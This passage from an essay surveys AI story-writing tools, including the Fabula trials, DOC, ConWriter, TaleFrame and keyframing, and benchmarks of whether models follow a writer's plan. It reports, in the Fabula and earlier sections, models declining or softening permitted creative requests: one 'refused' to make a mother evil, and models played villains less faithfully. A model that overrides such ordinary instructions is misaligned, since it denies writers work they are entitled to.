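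A model may fall back on a familiar plot because it fails to follow the writer's instructions or because the instructions leave the plot open. LaMDA turned cartographers into warriors despite a short, clear instruction, and models have since become much better at following such instructions. But if the writer had asked only for a town where heroes are born, warriors would have been a reasonable guess even for a capable model. Better models therefore help more with departures from the writer's plan than with gaps in it.

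The models' tendency to keep characters from behaving badly came largely from how companies had trained them, and less from a lack of ability. It persisted in later models. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested leading models on playing characters from across the moral range and found that they consistently played villains less faithfully. They had the most trouble with traits such as deceit, manipulation and selfishness, and models that were good at general conversation were not reliably good at playing villains. The test measured role play rather than plotting, but many plots depend on a character lying convincingly, and a model that makes liars too honest will weaken the scenes that follow from the lie.

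The playwrights objected to Dramatron's sequence of work, so newer models do not resolve the objection. DeepMind's *Fabula* runs on Gemini models several generations later than Dramatron's, but it keeps a hierarchy of plan and script. Better models also do not help a writer who wants to do the inventing. A participant in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study said of the difficulties of writing that "the challenges are why we do it", and asked whether making writing easier and faster would make it better.

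Writers who liked being led by the AI may lose something as the tools improve. Mosconi valued the mistakes of older models, and the suggestions to which Liu could say "Yes, and" were often disconnected from the story so far. A tool that follows the writer's plan more closely will produce fewer of both.

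## The 2026 Fabula trials, in which writers could edit the whole story plan

Fabula comes from some of the same researchers as Dramatron, but its story plan is far more detailed and writers can edit nearly all of it. Google DeepMind's trials, published in 2026, therefore test an obvious answer to writers' complaints, which is to show them the decisions behind each scene and let them change any they dislike.

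### How Fabula plans a story

A Fabula story has three layers. The story plan divides the story into scenes and describes each scene's events, place, time and social situation, as well as what the audience learns and feels. The beat plan divides each scene into beats and describes each beat in much the same way. The script contains the dialogue and action, usually no more than ten lines per beat.

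A program that the developers call a drama manager fills in these layers by prompting a language model many times. *Fabula*, the developers' paper, reports that they wrote 26 versions of the program, some based on particular theories of narrative. The drama manager can also write out what drives the characters. Each character has a public face and something to hide. Each relationship has a label, like "friends", and a note on what it is really like, such as who has power over whom. In every scene, each significant character has an objective, something at stake and an obstacle.

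In the hardware shop story, Ruth's objective in the second scene might be to learn what her father knew, with her trust in him at stake and his lying as the obstacle. A writer who preferred the silent version could change her objective to sparing him. These entries cover the plot events and character relationships that a three-line outline leaves to the model. But even a story with two characters and three scenes has 18 entries for objectives, stakes and obstacles alone.

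If the writer changes the plan, Fabula revises the script to match. If the writer adds an action to the script that contradicts the plan, Fabula revises the plan, unless the writer has switched this off.

The model proposes a complete plan, so writers don't have to fill one in. They can change any decision in it, but the model has usually made that decision first. The developers call this convergent iteration and compare it to searching Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which contains every possible book. Piotr Mirowski, who managed the project with Richard Evans, explains in an interview also titled *Fabula* that writers start with an option based on their idea and gradually sculpt it into what they want.

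### Architects and gardeners

Fabula has two views. The Architect view shows the story plan beside the script. The Gardener view shows only the script and the writer's instructions, and the story grows one beat at a time. The novelist George R. R. Martin uses these names for plotters, who plan a story in advance, and pantsers, who discover it as they write.

Martin calls himself a gardener, but he starts with some of the story planned. In *A Winter Garden*, Martin (2022) writes that he has had the ending and "the big set pieces" of *A Song of Ice and Fire* in his head for decades, while the details change as he writes. He adds that he could change his mind about which characters survive when he writes the next chapter. A tool for Martin would have to keep a few distant events fixed while letting everything before them change.

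Many writers already give up some control, but to their characters rather than to software. Foxwell, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2020), in *'I've learned I need to treat my characters like people'*, surveyed 181 published writers invited to appear at the Edinburgh International Book Festival. Thirteen percent had at least one character who seemed to act entirely independently. Another 27 percent said this began only at a certain point in the story, and 22 percent experienced it occasionally or didn't say when. Only about one in eight of those invited took part, and those with vivid experiences may have been keener to answer. Still, many writers are clearly used to being surprised by characters they themselves imagine. Writers whose characters start to act independently partway through a book may get little from a plan that fixes every character's motives before the writing begins.

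The Gardener view hides the story plan, but the model still writes each beat to fit it. When Mirowski tested an early prototype, he felt that the characters had some agency, which he later attributed to a plan he couldn't see. One participant in the trials, an interactive film director, enjoyed the effect and found the Gardener view more surprising than the Architect view. However, Mirowski says writers sometimes found the view inflexible because the story "continued along its own direction". An improviser can choose what happens in the next beat, but the model has already sketched out where the story is going.

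### Who took part

The developers interviewed 18 experts for an hour each about Fabula's design and held three-hour sessions with 25 writers and performers. One person did both, so there were 42 participants. More than 250 other writers tried the tool in a limited release, which included a short survey on whether they would recommend Fabula and whether it made them keener to write. The answers were encouraging, but the survey didn't cover control.

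During the study, Fabula ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. By February 2026 it had switched to Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the trials don't show how well the current version follows a writer's instructions.

The three-hour sessions left little time for writing. Participants spent the first 90 minutes on a presentation of Fabula and individual work with it, and the rest on a questionnaire and a group discussion. Most worked in theatre, film, television or universities. The group also included a magician and a freestyle rapper, but few if any novelists.

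DeepMind recruited the participants through personal networks and paid them, so the group was probably more open to AI than writers in general. Joining a developer's trial can also harm a writer's reputation. *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study* (Miller, 2026) reports that the 13 authors who took part in Google's Wordcraft workshop were facing a backlash for it four years later. Members of the Fabula team ran the sessions and analysed the transcripts themselves. They invited criticism and published a great deal of it. Because the team had reason to hope for praise, the complaints are stronger evidence than the praise.

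### How one change spread through a story

One performer said that adding a character without "messing up the rest of the plot" did not seem feasible. A playwright who teaches digital media design found that every time they had Fabula rewrite something, "it would rewrite the whole structure". In a separate interview about the design, the same playwright had spoken favourably of the Architect view's ability to "restructure all of the narrative to make sense". This ability is useful in a thorough revision but gets in the way when a writer wants to experiment with a single scene.

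The developers blame the coherence they designed into the tool. Fabula treats a story as one object whose parts must agree, while the participants treated their stories as loosely connected experiments. Suppose the writer of the hardware shop story adds Ruth's brother to the second scene. A coherent plan has to establish where he was in the first scene, whether he knew about the debt, and how he gets on with Ruth and Anton. If he knew and has already told Ruth, Anton's lie no longer works, so the quarrel has to change, and then the reconciliation. Each revision follows from the one before, but the writer may only have wanted to see how the scene worked with a third person.

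Another playwright had the opposite problem. They had changed scene 3 so that a character was locked up, but Fabula left the character free in scene 6. Making Fabula rewrite less would therefore not be a solution, because it would leave more contradictions like this one. The software needs to change whatever the writer's decision requires and leave the rest alone, but the edit itself often doesn't show which changes are required. Better models should be good at catching such contradictions, but they would still have to guess, or ask, whether the writer was only trying out the brother or meant to keep him.

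The paper cites seven participants, all from the writing sessions, for a loss of agency, but their complaints differed. One struggled to steer the story, one wanted to insert a scene, and one wanted to know more clearly how edits to the script affected the plan. The playwright with the escaped prisoner is also among the seven. The paper describes three of them as playwrights, one as a poet and performer, and the others as a performer, a professor and a magician. Seven out of 25 is a count of people who raised the matter, not a survey result. The trials are better evidence of how Fabula takes control away than of how many professional writers would mind.

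Inexperience may explain some of the trouble. The developers admit they provided no tutorials for some functions, and a few participants may not have known they could stop script edits from altering the plan. But the developers accept that their design caused the main problem.

The way Fabula's developers improved it may have made it harder to notice when an edit changed more of a story than the writer wanted. They had a language model rate generated stories against 63 guidelines, which they drew from books on storytelling and a test of creative writing, and used the ratings to develop better drama managers. The examples in the paper, such as having no inconsistencies, all describe qualities of a story, not how much of it should survive an edit. The ratings also reflected whether Fabula had followed instructions, but writers seldom think to tell a tool to leave everything else as it was.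 Replacing one good scene with another would therefore not lower Fabula's ratings, even if the writer was fond of the original.

### Characters who stayed the same

Some of the writers' decisions did not spread through the story at all, because the model did not follow them. A performer who tried to make a mother evil said that the software "refused". A comedian and playwright wanted an older woman to be sassy, like Central Asian women they knew, but she kept coming out bland in the generated text. Letting writers describe a character is of limited use if the model softens the description. These failures of plan adherence closely resemble what playwrights had reported in earlier trials with older models.

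Others found that the model filled in details they had left blank on purpose. One playwright gave no sign of the characters' backgrounds, and the model made them white and middle class. A professor of performance design described a character in gender-neutral terms, and the model kept turning the character into a white man in his forties. Scriptwriters may leave such details open so that a director can cast whomever they like.

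A Polish playwright and director raised a similar objection to the plan itself, saying that fixing what the audience should feel is the opposite of "Open Form", which leaves a play open to as many interpretations as possible. Fabula, which lets writers specify a great deal, is less suited to those who want to leave something unspecified.

### What worked, and for whom

Participants were most positive about structure. The interactive film director thought Fabula was "terrific" at turning an idea into a workable scene, and a playwright called it good at setting scenes but "not great at dialogue". Several of the experts interviewed thought it asked the right questions about character development. The playwright who had complained about whole-plot rewrites still said that tracking beats across a storyline had given them new ideas about structure.

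The developers also used the questionnaires to calculate a Creativity Support Index, a standard score for creative software. It was highest among novices and people who had worked in film, and lowest among theatre makers. With only 25 people split by background, some groups must have been very small. The index includes questions about enjoyment, expressiveness and whether the results were worth the effort, but none about who controlled the story, so it can't show that novices had more control. They may, though, have had fewer fixed ideas that the tool could disrupt.

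The difference between film and theatre more likely arose because people from film were working in a form they knew and the theatre makers often weren't. Fabula's scenes and beats come partly from Robert McKee's *Story*, a well-known screenwriting manual, and participants complained that it kept producing screenplays when they asked for plays.

### Whether the story still felt like theirs

Questionnaire answers about ownership and pride were mixed. In the discussions, two participants felt ownership or agency because they had edited so much. Three others observed that most of the output was AI-generated, and two playwrights missed an authorial voice. The freestyle rapper found most of the output inspiring, but credited this to the large amount of their own material they had put in at the start.

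The rapper also worried that Fabula might give other people with similar prompts the same story, and asked whether the result would be "my story" or that of a thousand others. More control over the plan would help with this only if writers used it to move away from the model's first proposal.

A television producer and screenwriter objected to being "just a sort of arbiter of what is good or bad", which describes convergent iteration at its least appealing, with the model making proposals and the writer judging them. The Polish playwright said that reviewing the generated versions took longer than writing a scene from scratch. Several participants would use Fabula only in the early stages. One playwright would use it "at the very beginning" for ideas and never in production, and a television screenwriter would move the first draft into an ordinary script editor and rewrite the dialogue there.

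### The changes DeepMind made

The developers responded to many of the complaints by changing the tool:

| What participants found | What the developers did |
|---|---|
| Local changes disturbed the rest of the plot | Added locks that protect chosen parts of the plan |
| They could not easily add a character or a scene | Added buttons to insert and delete elements and scenes |
| The full plan was too much to take in at once | Made Fabula build the plan in stages, starting with characters |
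| They missed the fluidity of a chatbot | Added a chat window beside the plan |
| Working upwards from the script was harder than working down from the plan | Left improvements for future work |

Locks are the most direct way to keep edits from spreading. Martin could lock his set pieces and let everything else develop. But locks protect only what the writer thinks to lock, and they can preserve a mistake. If the playwright had locked scene 6 before sending the character to prison in scene 3, the character would still have been free in scene 6. Locking everything except one scene would keep a change local, but the writer would have to find and repair any contradictions.

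There is little evidence of how well the changes work. The developers report that writers in follow-up sessions liked the added flexibility, but they cite only two people. One was the interactive film director, who had liked Fabula from the start and was using it to explore branching storylines. The other was a youth theatre producer who was new to the tool. None of the seven participants cited for a loss of agency appears in this follow-up, although they were best placed to judge whether the problem had gone.

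The youth theatre producer and two other newcomers from interactive theatre also saw the new functions used on the script of *Plan 9 from Outer Space*, Ed Wood's famously bad science-fiction film. They praised the chatbot for identifying the weakest character and suggesting improvements, which Fabula could use to regenerate scenes. None of them had written the film, so they had little reason to mind other changes to the script.

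## Tests of whether language models follow an author's plan

The Fabula participants described edits that changed more than intended and instructions that the model ignored, but three-hour sessions can't show how often either happens. Computer scientists measure such failures by generating many stories and scoring them. Most of their tests count contradictions within a story, and only a few compare the story with what someone asked for.

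### Why an outline leaves so much open

A language model gives a probability to every story that could follow an outline. If *o* is the outline and the story *s* consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability is a product with one factor per token:

p(s | o) = p(t₁ | o) × p(t₂ | o, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | o, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The model picks each token according to these probabilities, so in effect it draws one story from all those that fit the outline, with probability p(s | o). Plot developments common in the training text get high probabilities, and later training on people's ratings raises some of them further. In the hardware shop story, this would probably favour the quarrel over the silence the writer had pictured.

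Counting relationships shows roughly how much an outline leaves open. Suppose a writer plans a story with six characters and 12 scenes. The characters form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and each pair has some relationship in each scene, so the story contains 15 × 12 = 180 relationships. An outline that describes one relationship per scene fixes 12 of them and leaves 168 to the tool or to chance. Even if two characters could only be friendly, neutral or hostile, there would be 3¹⁶⁸, or about 10⁸⁰, ways to fill in the rest.

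The number of real decisions is much smaller, because most relationships carry over from one scene to the next and some characters never meet. The writer also won't care about most of the 168. But if the writer had firm views about 20 of them, and the model matched those views four times out of five, a typical draft would get four relationships wrong. If the choices were independent, the chance of getting all 20 right would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. Asking for another draft may not help, since the model tends to repeat the same familiar choices.

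Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, measured how similar language models' stories are. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs post short stories, and had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write stories for the same prompts. A judge then read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. People judged 100 of these sets, and when the story to match came from a model, they chose a different model's story over a human one 91 percent of the time. In a much larger comparison that used software as the judge, two stories by the same model usually matched in 80 to 90 percent of cases, against 31 percent for two stories by humans. Changing the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, made little difference, and neither did telling the model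 what to avoid.

The stories were only 200 to 300 words long, and the prompts were looser than most outlines, but longer fiction seems to show the same pattern. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), a study of Chinese literature, reports that when several models were given the same opening to continue, nearly all the continuations developed in the same way, with a strong tendency towards battles.

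### Following a plan without contradictions

If the plan for the shop story rules out a quarrel, a draft that contains one breaks the plan but can still be free of contradictions. Another draft might keep Ruth and Anton silent, as planned, but call the lender Mr Hale in one scene and Mr Hall in the next. The draft with the quarrel would score better on a test that counts contradictions, but the writer would almost certainly prefer the other, because the wrong name takes only a few seconds to correct.

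Models can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned 100 film synopses into specifications for interactive stories. Each specification listed the main plot steps in order, the facts at the start, and commitments such as a betrayal that must come after an alliance. One model narrated the story while another played a character who tried to rush or derail it. The run ended as soon as the narrator contradicted an established fact, broke a commitment or ignored the character's actions.

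GPT-5.2 lasted longest, an average of 33 turns, but it completed only 10 percent of the planned plot steps, the least of the six models. It may have avoided contradictions because so little happened in its stories. DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted 16 turns and completed 15 percent.

These runs were harder than ordinary co-writing because a writer doesn't normally try to sabotage the story. When the researchers made the player cooperative, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, lasted 46 turns instead of 22, but it still didn't achieve everything the specification required in any of the 100 stories. With the hostile player, adding a memory system to the same model cut the runs that ended in a broken commitment from 26 to 4, but the runs in which the narrator ignored the player's action rose from 13 to 38. A story tool could likewise follow the plan so strictly that it ignores the writer's latest instruction.

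### DOC and the detailed outline

Research on this problem is older than ChatGPT. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022) designed DOC (Detailed Outline Control) to improve on Re3, a system that drafted stories of a few thousand words from a three-point outline but often omitted parts of the outline.

The detailed outliner split each point of the outline into smaller events, then split those again, noting the setting and characters of each. In one example, Jenna plans to marry Brian until his former girlfriend returns, and then decides she is better off alone. The outliner added that Jenna overhears Brian and his former girlfriend talking and confronts Brian, who confesses that he still has feelings for his former girlfriend. Writers complain about plot events like these, but here they appeared in the outline, where a writer could change them before the system drafted any prose.

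The detailed controller kept the draft close to the outline. It was a small separate model that estimated whether the passage so far matched the current event, and it adjusted the main model's choice of each token:

adjusted score = main model's score + λ × controller's score

The control strength λ started at zero for each event and rose as the passage went on, until the draft had covered the event. The controller's training data included passages that began on topic and then strayed, so that it would learn to detect drift. Stronger control kept the text closer to the event but made it narrow and repetitive.

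Paid readers compared passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words from 20 stories by each system. They could approve of both passages or neither, so the percentages are meaningful only as a comparison:

| Readers judged the passage to be | Re3 | DOC |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent in plot | 45.1% | 67.6% |
| Relevant to the outline | 37.1% | 65.3% |
| Interesting | 39.4% | 60.1% |

DOC followed details less well. Only 58.5 percent of the lowest-level events in its outlines occurred in the right passage or one next to it, compared with 37.8 percent when the researchers switched off the controller. The drafting model could process just 1,024 tokens at a time, the same limit that had caused problems for Wordcraft's users, so these figures are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

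The study also had people judge stories based on their own plans, comparing two systems, DOC and Re3. Twenty paid workers each wrote a premise, spent up to 15 minutes editing the plans that the software produced from it, and read the resulting stories. Eighty percent said DOC gave them more control, 5 percent chose Re3, and the rest had no preference. They also judged that DOC's passages followed their intentions better in 80 percent of comparisons. Some of this advantage came from the design of the experiment, because users could edit three levels of outline with DOC and only one with Re3. But some workers liked having more levels to edit. One wanted to "control as much detail as possible" and not leave much of the plot to chance.

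Other workers were less satisfied. One felt little control over either system, and another said that the stories only hinted at parts of what they had imagined. A third thought that DOC followed the outline more closely but that Re3 produced fewer contradictions and possibly the better story. The workers were not professional authors, and 15 minutes is little time to become attached to a plan. Even so, researchers running later tests have rarely asked the person who made the plan whether the story followed it.

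### Counting contradictions in long stories

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, introduced ConStory-Bench, which other researchers now use to test story systems. It consists of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, in four types:

| Task | What the prompt supplies | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A minimal setup | 751 |
| Continuation | The opening of a story | 432 |
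| Expansion | A short but fairly complete outline | 422 |
| Completion | A beginning and an ending | 395 |

The judge is o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. It searches each story for five kinds of problem: timeline and plot, characters, the fictional world, factual details, and style. It then pairs passages that may conflict and quotes both as evidence. It counts a problem with a relationship if, for example, a character forgets someone they know or an important conflict disappears from the story.

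GPT-5 with reasoning made the fewest errors, at 0.11 per 10,000 words, or about one in every 11 stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 0.31 per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.52 and GPT-4o made 0.71. Most models made more errors on generation tasks than on the other tasks, which suggests that a fuller plan helps a model stay consistent.

The true error rates must be higher, because the judge misses errors. The researchers tested it by planting 1,000 errors in 200 stories, and it found 550. Two professional web novelists found less than a fifth of them, but they earned a dollar a story and read all 200 in two days, so they can't have read very carefully. The scoring also doesn't count repeated mistakes. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) reports that ConStory-Bench's published code counts how many of 19 types of error occur in a story, not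 how many times each occurs.

None of this measures whether a story follows its plan, even for the expansion tasks, where the prompt is most like a writer's outline. One of them asks for a story about a pizza shop manager in Alaska who meets a bull moose on a late-night delivery and doesn't get a tip. If a model replaced the moose with a bear throughout, the story's score would not drop, because the judge compares the story only with itself.

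### Systems that keep a record of the story

Several systems from 2026 try to prevent contradictions by keeping a structured record of the story as they write. ConWriter, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, has the most detailed rules. One part of its record holds things that should stay fixed, such as the premise, the characters' attributes and the rules of the fictional world. The other holds events, the current state of each character, their relationships, the timeline and unfinished business. Before each scene, the system lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what it must not change. For the silent version of the second shop scene, the lists might look like this:

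- **Already true:** Ruth and Anton don't know about the debt.
- **Must change:** Both of them learn of it from the lender.
- **Must not happen:** They talk about it.

If the draft breaks one of these conditions, ConWriter rewrites the sentences responsible and checks again. It adds the scene to the record only when no serious violation remains. A writer with a firm plan would want something close to this, but in the published tests the software derived the conditions from the prompt, and the score counted contradictions in the finished story.

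The researchers compared ConWriter with asking the same model for a story directly, and with an older system called DOME. They used 20 ConStory-Bench prompts, three lengths and three models. ConWriter matched or beat the model alone in every comparison, usually cutting the error rate by at least half. But some of these reductions involve very few errors. With GPT-5.4-nano at 12,000 words, a 59 percent reduction meant a fall from about two errors to one across 20 stories.

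Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, is designed for novels. After each chapter, the model updates a record of every character's location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. It also lists past events that the outline doesn't mention, and setups that the story hasn't yet resolved, such as a planted clue. When a relationship changes, the new description replaces the old one. The model can search earlier chapters and correct factual errors in them, which would be useful in a first draft but less welcome in a chapter the writer had already approved.

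The researchers compared NSTAgent with a method that rewrites a summary of the story after each chapter. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two methods were about equally consistent at 10,000 words, but NSTAgent was more consistent from 20,000 words upwards. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent was more consistent at every length, and a 100,000-word story cost about $1.32 to generate. At that length, NSTAgent still made about seven contradictions per 10,000 words, which would mean roughly 70 in a novel. A language model wrote the outline that both methods used, so the experiment did not test either method on a human author's plan.

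*From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) describes Magnet, a system that gives the characters more influence over the plot. The user supplies a goal for the story and a profile of each character, including relationships. A language model playing each character proposes an action. Another model rejects proposals that are vague, repetitive or out of character, and a narrator, Claude Opus 4.7, chooses among the rest and writes the next paragraph. The system stores the resulting facts about the characters and their world as a network of linked entries.

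Magnet also replaces the story's goal when the characters achieve it or make no progress for 15 steps. Every 40 steps it moves the story into a new area of life, such as from a conflict at work to one in the family. These changes keep a long story from repeating itself, but they would be a serious nuisance to a writer who had already planned the story. Ho and colleagues compared Magnet with two other multi-agent systems and with Opus 4.7 on its own, using five stories at each of two lengths. Magnet received the fewest criticisms and the highest ratings at both lengths.

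The results below are not comparable with one another, because each team used its own measure and its own judge:

| System | Test | Comparison | With the system | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConWriter | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 12,000 words | 0.66 errors per 10,000 words, model alone | 0.33 | o4-mini |
| NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, 100,000 words | 9.4 contradictions per 10,000 words, rewritten summary | 7.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
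| Magnet | 100 pages | 201 editorial criticisms, Opus 4.7 alone | 86 | GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 |

All three systems mostly record a model's earlier choices. In the story with six characters and 12 scenes, such a system could fill in all 180 pair-states, but the writer would still have chosen only 12 of them. An editing interface would make the record more useful to the writer.

### Scores against a written specification

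Two other studies from 2026 come closer to measuring whether a story contains what someone asked for. In *MUSE*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) say a story must meet four separate requirements: it must follow the request, follow the plan for each scene, give characters distinct voices, and be coherent. Their system plans each scene as a change, such as trust turning into betrayal, and records what forces that change. They tested it with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two slightly older models, partly on WritingBench, which scores a text against criteria drawn from the request.

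MUSE scored 1.1 to 6.2 points higher than the same models given a single prompt. None of the other multi-stage systems in the comparison improved on the single prompt. Elaborate planning meant to give a story more structure can therefore make a tool worse at doing what the user asked. However, the model generates MUSE's scene plans, so following them is not the same as following a writer's own scenes.

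In the other study, *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026), people wrote the specifications for 160 short-story tasks. Each task combined plot requirements with requirements for wording, length or point of view. One task was to write a story about a maintenance worker on a spaceship who thinks she is the last human alive. The story must reveal that she is an android and end with her opening a hidden room full of sleeping children.

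Six models received each task in two ways, either all at once or one requirement at a time over five to nine turns. In the second case, they wrote a new version after each turn. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did nearly all of the scoring. The six models earned 85 percent of the available marks for meeting the requirements when they received the whole task at once, and 74 percent when the requirements came one at a time.

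The stories also became less well structured. The researchers combined the two results in a measure called Creative Integrity:

Creative Integrity = A × (S − 1) / 4

Here A is the share of marks a story earns for meeting the requirements, and S is a rating of its structure from 1 to 5. Because the formula multiplies them, a story must do well on both to get a high score. The average fell from 0.49 to 0.35. Structure was worse with gradual instructions even among pairs of stories that met the same share of requirements. So a model may add the hidden room when told to, but not prepare for it earlier in the story. Three human raters who compared 50 pairs of stories also preferred the structure of those written from complete instructions.

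This matters most to pantsers, who write without an outline and so can't give complete instructions at the start. The six models were all small, with at most about 20 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models would probably do better. Gemma 4 12B kept 88 percent of its Creative Integrity score, while Granite 4 H Tiny kept only 45 percent, so the size of the drop depends at least partly on the model.

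### Who judges the stories

Using a language model as the judge makes these tests affordable but also affects the results. On ConStory-Bench's generation prompts, o4-mini found 1.3 errors per 10,000 words in 12,000-word stories that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote without help. In Wan and Chen's test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 6.2 in somewhat shorter stories by the same model, again counting types of error. Much of the gap probably comes from a difference in how strict the judges were, though the two tests also used different selections of prompts and the lower figure comes from only five stories.

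A survey by Liu, Joshi and Dawson, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), reports that model judges' ratings agree closely with people's when they rank story systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. This weakness matters less to a researcher comparing two systems than to a novelist working on one story. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) goes further and argues that language models can't reliably tell good fiction from bad. The researchers behind Magnet checked a sample of their model judges' criticisms and agreed with more than 80 percent of them. That check could catch unfair criticisms but not faults the judges had missed.

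Most of the tests also reward coherence, which writers don't always want. If Anton says he has never heard of the lender and a letter later proves that he has, the two statements conflict because he lied. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish deliberate contradictions from mistakes. A system that repairs every apparent contradiction could remove a lie, an unreliable narrator or a surprise that the plot depends on.

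Professional authors hardly appear in this research. The two web novelists who checked ConStory-Bench were looking for planted errors in stories they had no personal stake in, and neither they nor the model judges could know what a writer had pictured but left out of the prompt. One worker who tested DOC could compare the stories with their own vision, and said DOC's story fitted it better in almost every case. The worker added that they might have enjoyed the other system's story more if they hadn't known the outline.

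## Experiments with finer control over events and characters

Systems like ConWriter and NSTAgent keep a record of a story's events and relationships, but the model fills it in. Several teams have built interfaces that let the writer fill in these details instead, using cards, linked boxes, keyframes or beats. These interfaces respond most directly to authors' objection about losing control, because they cover the decisions that an outline leaves to the model. Most of the experiments measure story quality or how much control people feel they have, but very few check whether the text follows what the writer specified.

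### TaleFrame's cards

TaleFrame users first make entity cards, which hold a character's name, identity, motivation and personality traits, and event cards, which describe what happens, when and where. The user drags an event onto a canvas, attaches the characters who take part, and draws a line from one character to another to create a relationship. Clicking the line opens its settings. To complete the outline, the user writes a title and description and assigns each event to the beginning, middle, climax or ending.

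Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a college student who was turning a series of pictures into a story. He attached both boys to the first event, in which Jack shoves Ryan, then drew a line from Jack to Ryan and described the relationship as intense and weak but growing stronger. In the second event the boys confront each other, so he made the line run both ways.

When the user clicks "Generate", TaleFrame converts the canvas into JSON, a text format that stores each piece of information under a label. It sends the JSON to Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model from 2024 that Wang and colleagues had trained further for this task. The model writes the story, and three other language models score it and suggest improvements. The user can then change the cards and generate the story again.

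These cards would let the writer of the hardware shop story specify most of the second scene. The writer would create an entity card each for Ruth, Anton and the lender, an event card for the scene, and a relationship for each of the three pairs. That comes to 36 fields, although attaching and connecting the cards fills in some of them.

The cards cover an event's participants, place and time, but TaleFrame has no way to link one event to another as cause and effect. The writer could specify that the lender mentions the debt and that Ruth and Anton then serve customers in silence, but not that they are silent because of what the lender said. TaleFrame handles only linear time, so it can't produce flashbacks. Wang and colleagues also report that the model often has trouble getting the order of events right when several characters are involved.

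The fine-tuning may have biased Llama's writing. Wang and colleagues took 9,851 stories from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories in a small child's vocabulary. They used GPT-4o to break each story down into the four units and a GPT-4 model to write a new story from the result. GPT-4o then picked the better of the two versions, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer the winners. Because GPT-4o judged qualities such as readability and emotional authenticity, a new version could win even if it had drifted from the plan. By the researchers' count, 9,453 of the stories were positive overall and only 15 were negative, so the training offered little help to a writer who wants a tragedy.

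### What the removal test measured

To find out how much each unit contributed, Wang and colleagues trained four more versions of the model, leaving out one unit each time. All five versions wrote stories from the same 196 test plans. GPT-4o scored the stories from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, rating each story three times.

| Unit removed | Scores that fell significantly | Largest fall in any score |
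|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 5 of 7 | 0.11 |
| Entities | 3 of 7 | 0.10 |
| Events | 1 of 7 | 0.09 |
| Outline | 1 of 7 | 0.08 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that relationships and entities matter most to the quality of a story. That would fit writers' emphasis on how characters treat one another, but the evidence is weak. Without relationships, the emotion score fell only from 3.77 to 3.66. The test also involved 28 comparisons, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. None of the ten significant results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons.

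The result for events shows why these scores are weak evidence about control. Without event cards, the model had to infer what happened from the other units, yet only readability fell significantly. A model can evidently write about as well when it invents the events as when the user supplies them. Writers who object to story tools could accept this finding and still want to choose the events themselves.

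A second comparison is closer to a test of plan adherence. The researchers used three automatic measures of similarity in wording and meaning to compare the generated stories with the preferred versions in their dataset. The version with all four units produced the most similar stories, so a fuller plan does seem to bring the text closer to a particular story. But software had extracted the plans from existing children's stories, and the test didn't involve a writer who had a different version in mind.

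The user study can't fill this gap because its participants were the same 19 people who had helped with the design, and only one was a professional writer. They spent 20 to 35 minutes making a story from a picture and gave TaleFrame average ratings of 4.2 to 4.7 out of 5, with the lowest for its help in finding timing problems in complex stories. The picture supplied most of the events, so they had less reason than a novelist to mind what the model added. Even so, in an earlier workshop with paper cards, the student who later wrote about Jack and Ryan said he had to revise several times and wanted an easier way to edit the details.

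### Fixing some moments and leaving the rest

In animation, a lead artist draws the most important frames, called keyframes, and assistants draw the frames between them. *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing*, published in August 2026, applies this idea to fiction. Writers fix the main events and describe the characters at chosen moments, and GPT-4.1 fills in the rest.

A character keyframe lists physical, psychological and social traits. The writer of the shop story might make Ruth resentful in the first scene and protective in the third, then ask the model to suggest her traits in the second. The writer can change any of the suggested traits. Many tools offer a single character sheet for the whole story, which can't record how a character changes between scenes.

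The system also writes a first-person account of each event from each character's point of view. The writer selects the parts to emphasise, and the model combines them into a third-person scene. For example, Little Red Riding Hood tells the Wolf where she is going. In her account, he seemed kind and she was curious, while in the Wolf's, she trusted him quickly and he spoke softly. Depending on which parts the writer selects, the scene can be about her trust and his opportunism or her curiosity and his manipulation. This gives the writer direct control over the characters' relationship without changing the event. Colours in the finished text show which character's account each passage came from.

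The first of two tests compared the system's keyframed stories with stories that GPT-4.1 wrote directly from the same 100 outlines. A scoring model trained on experts' preferences scored the keyframed version higher in 72 cases. Three experienced professional writers also compared 30 of the pairs. By majority vote, they preferred the keyframed story's characterisation in 29 pairs and the story overall in 25. When they preferred the directly written version, they praised its pacing and cleaner sentences. One complaint about the keyframed stories was "overwriting".

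No writer controlled any of these stories. The software suggested the characters' traits and randomly chose which parts of the first-person accounts to use. The improvement therefore came from the additional stages of generation, and someone who never used the controls would presumably get it too.

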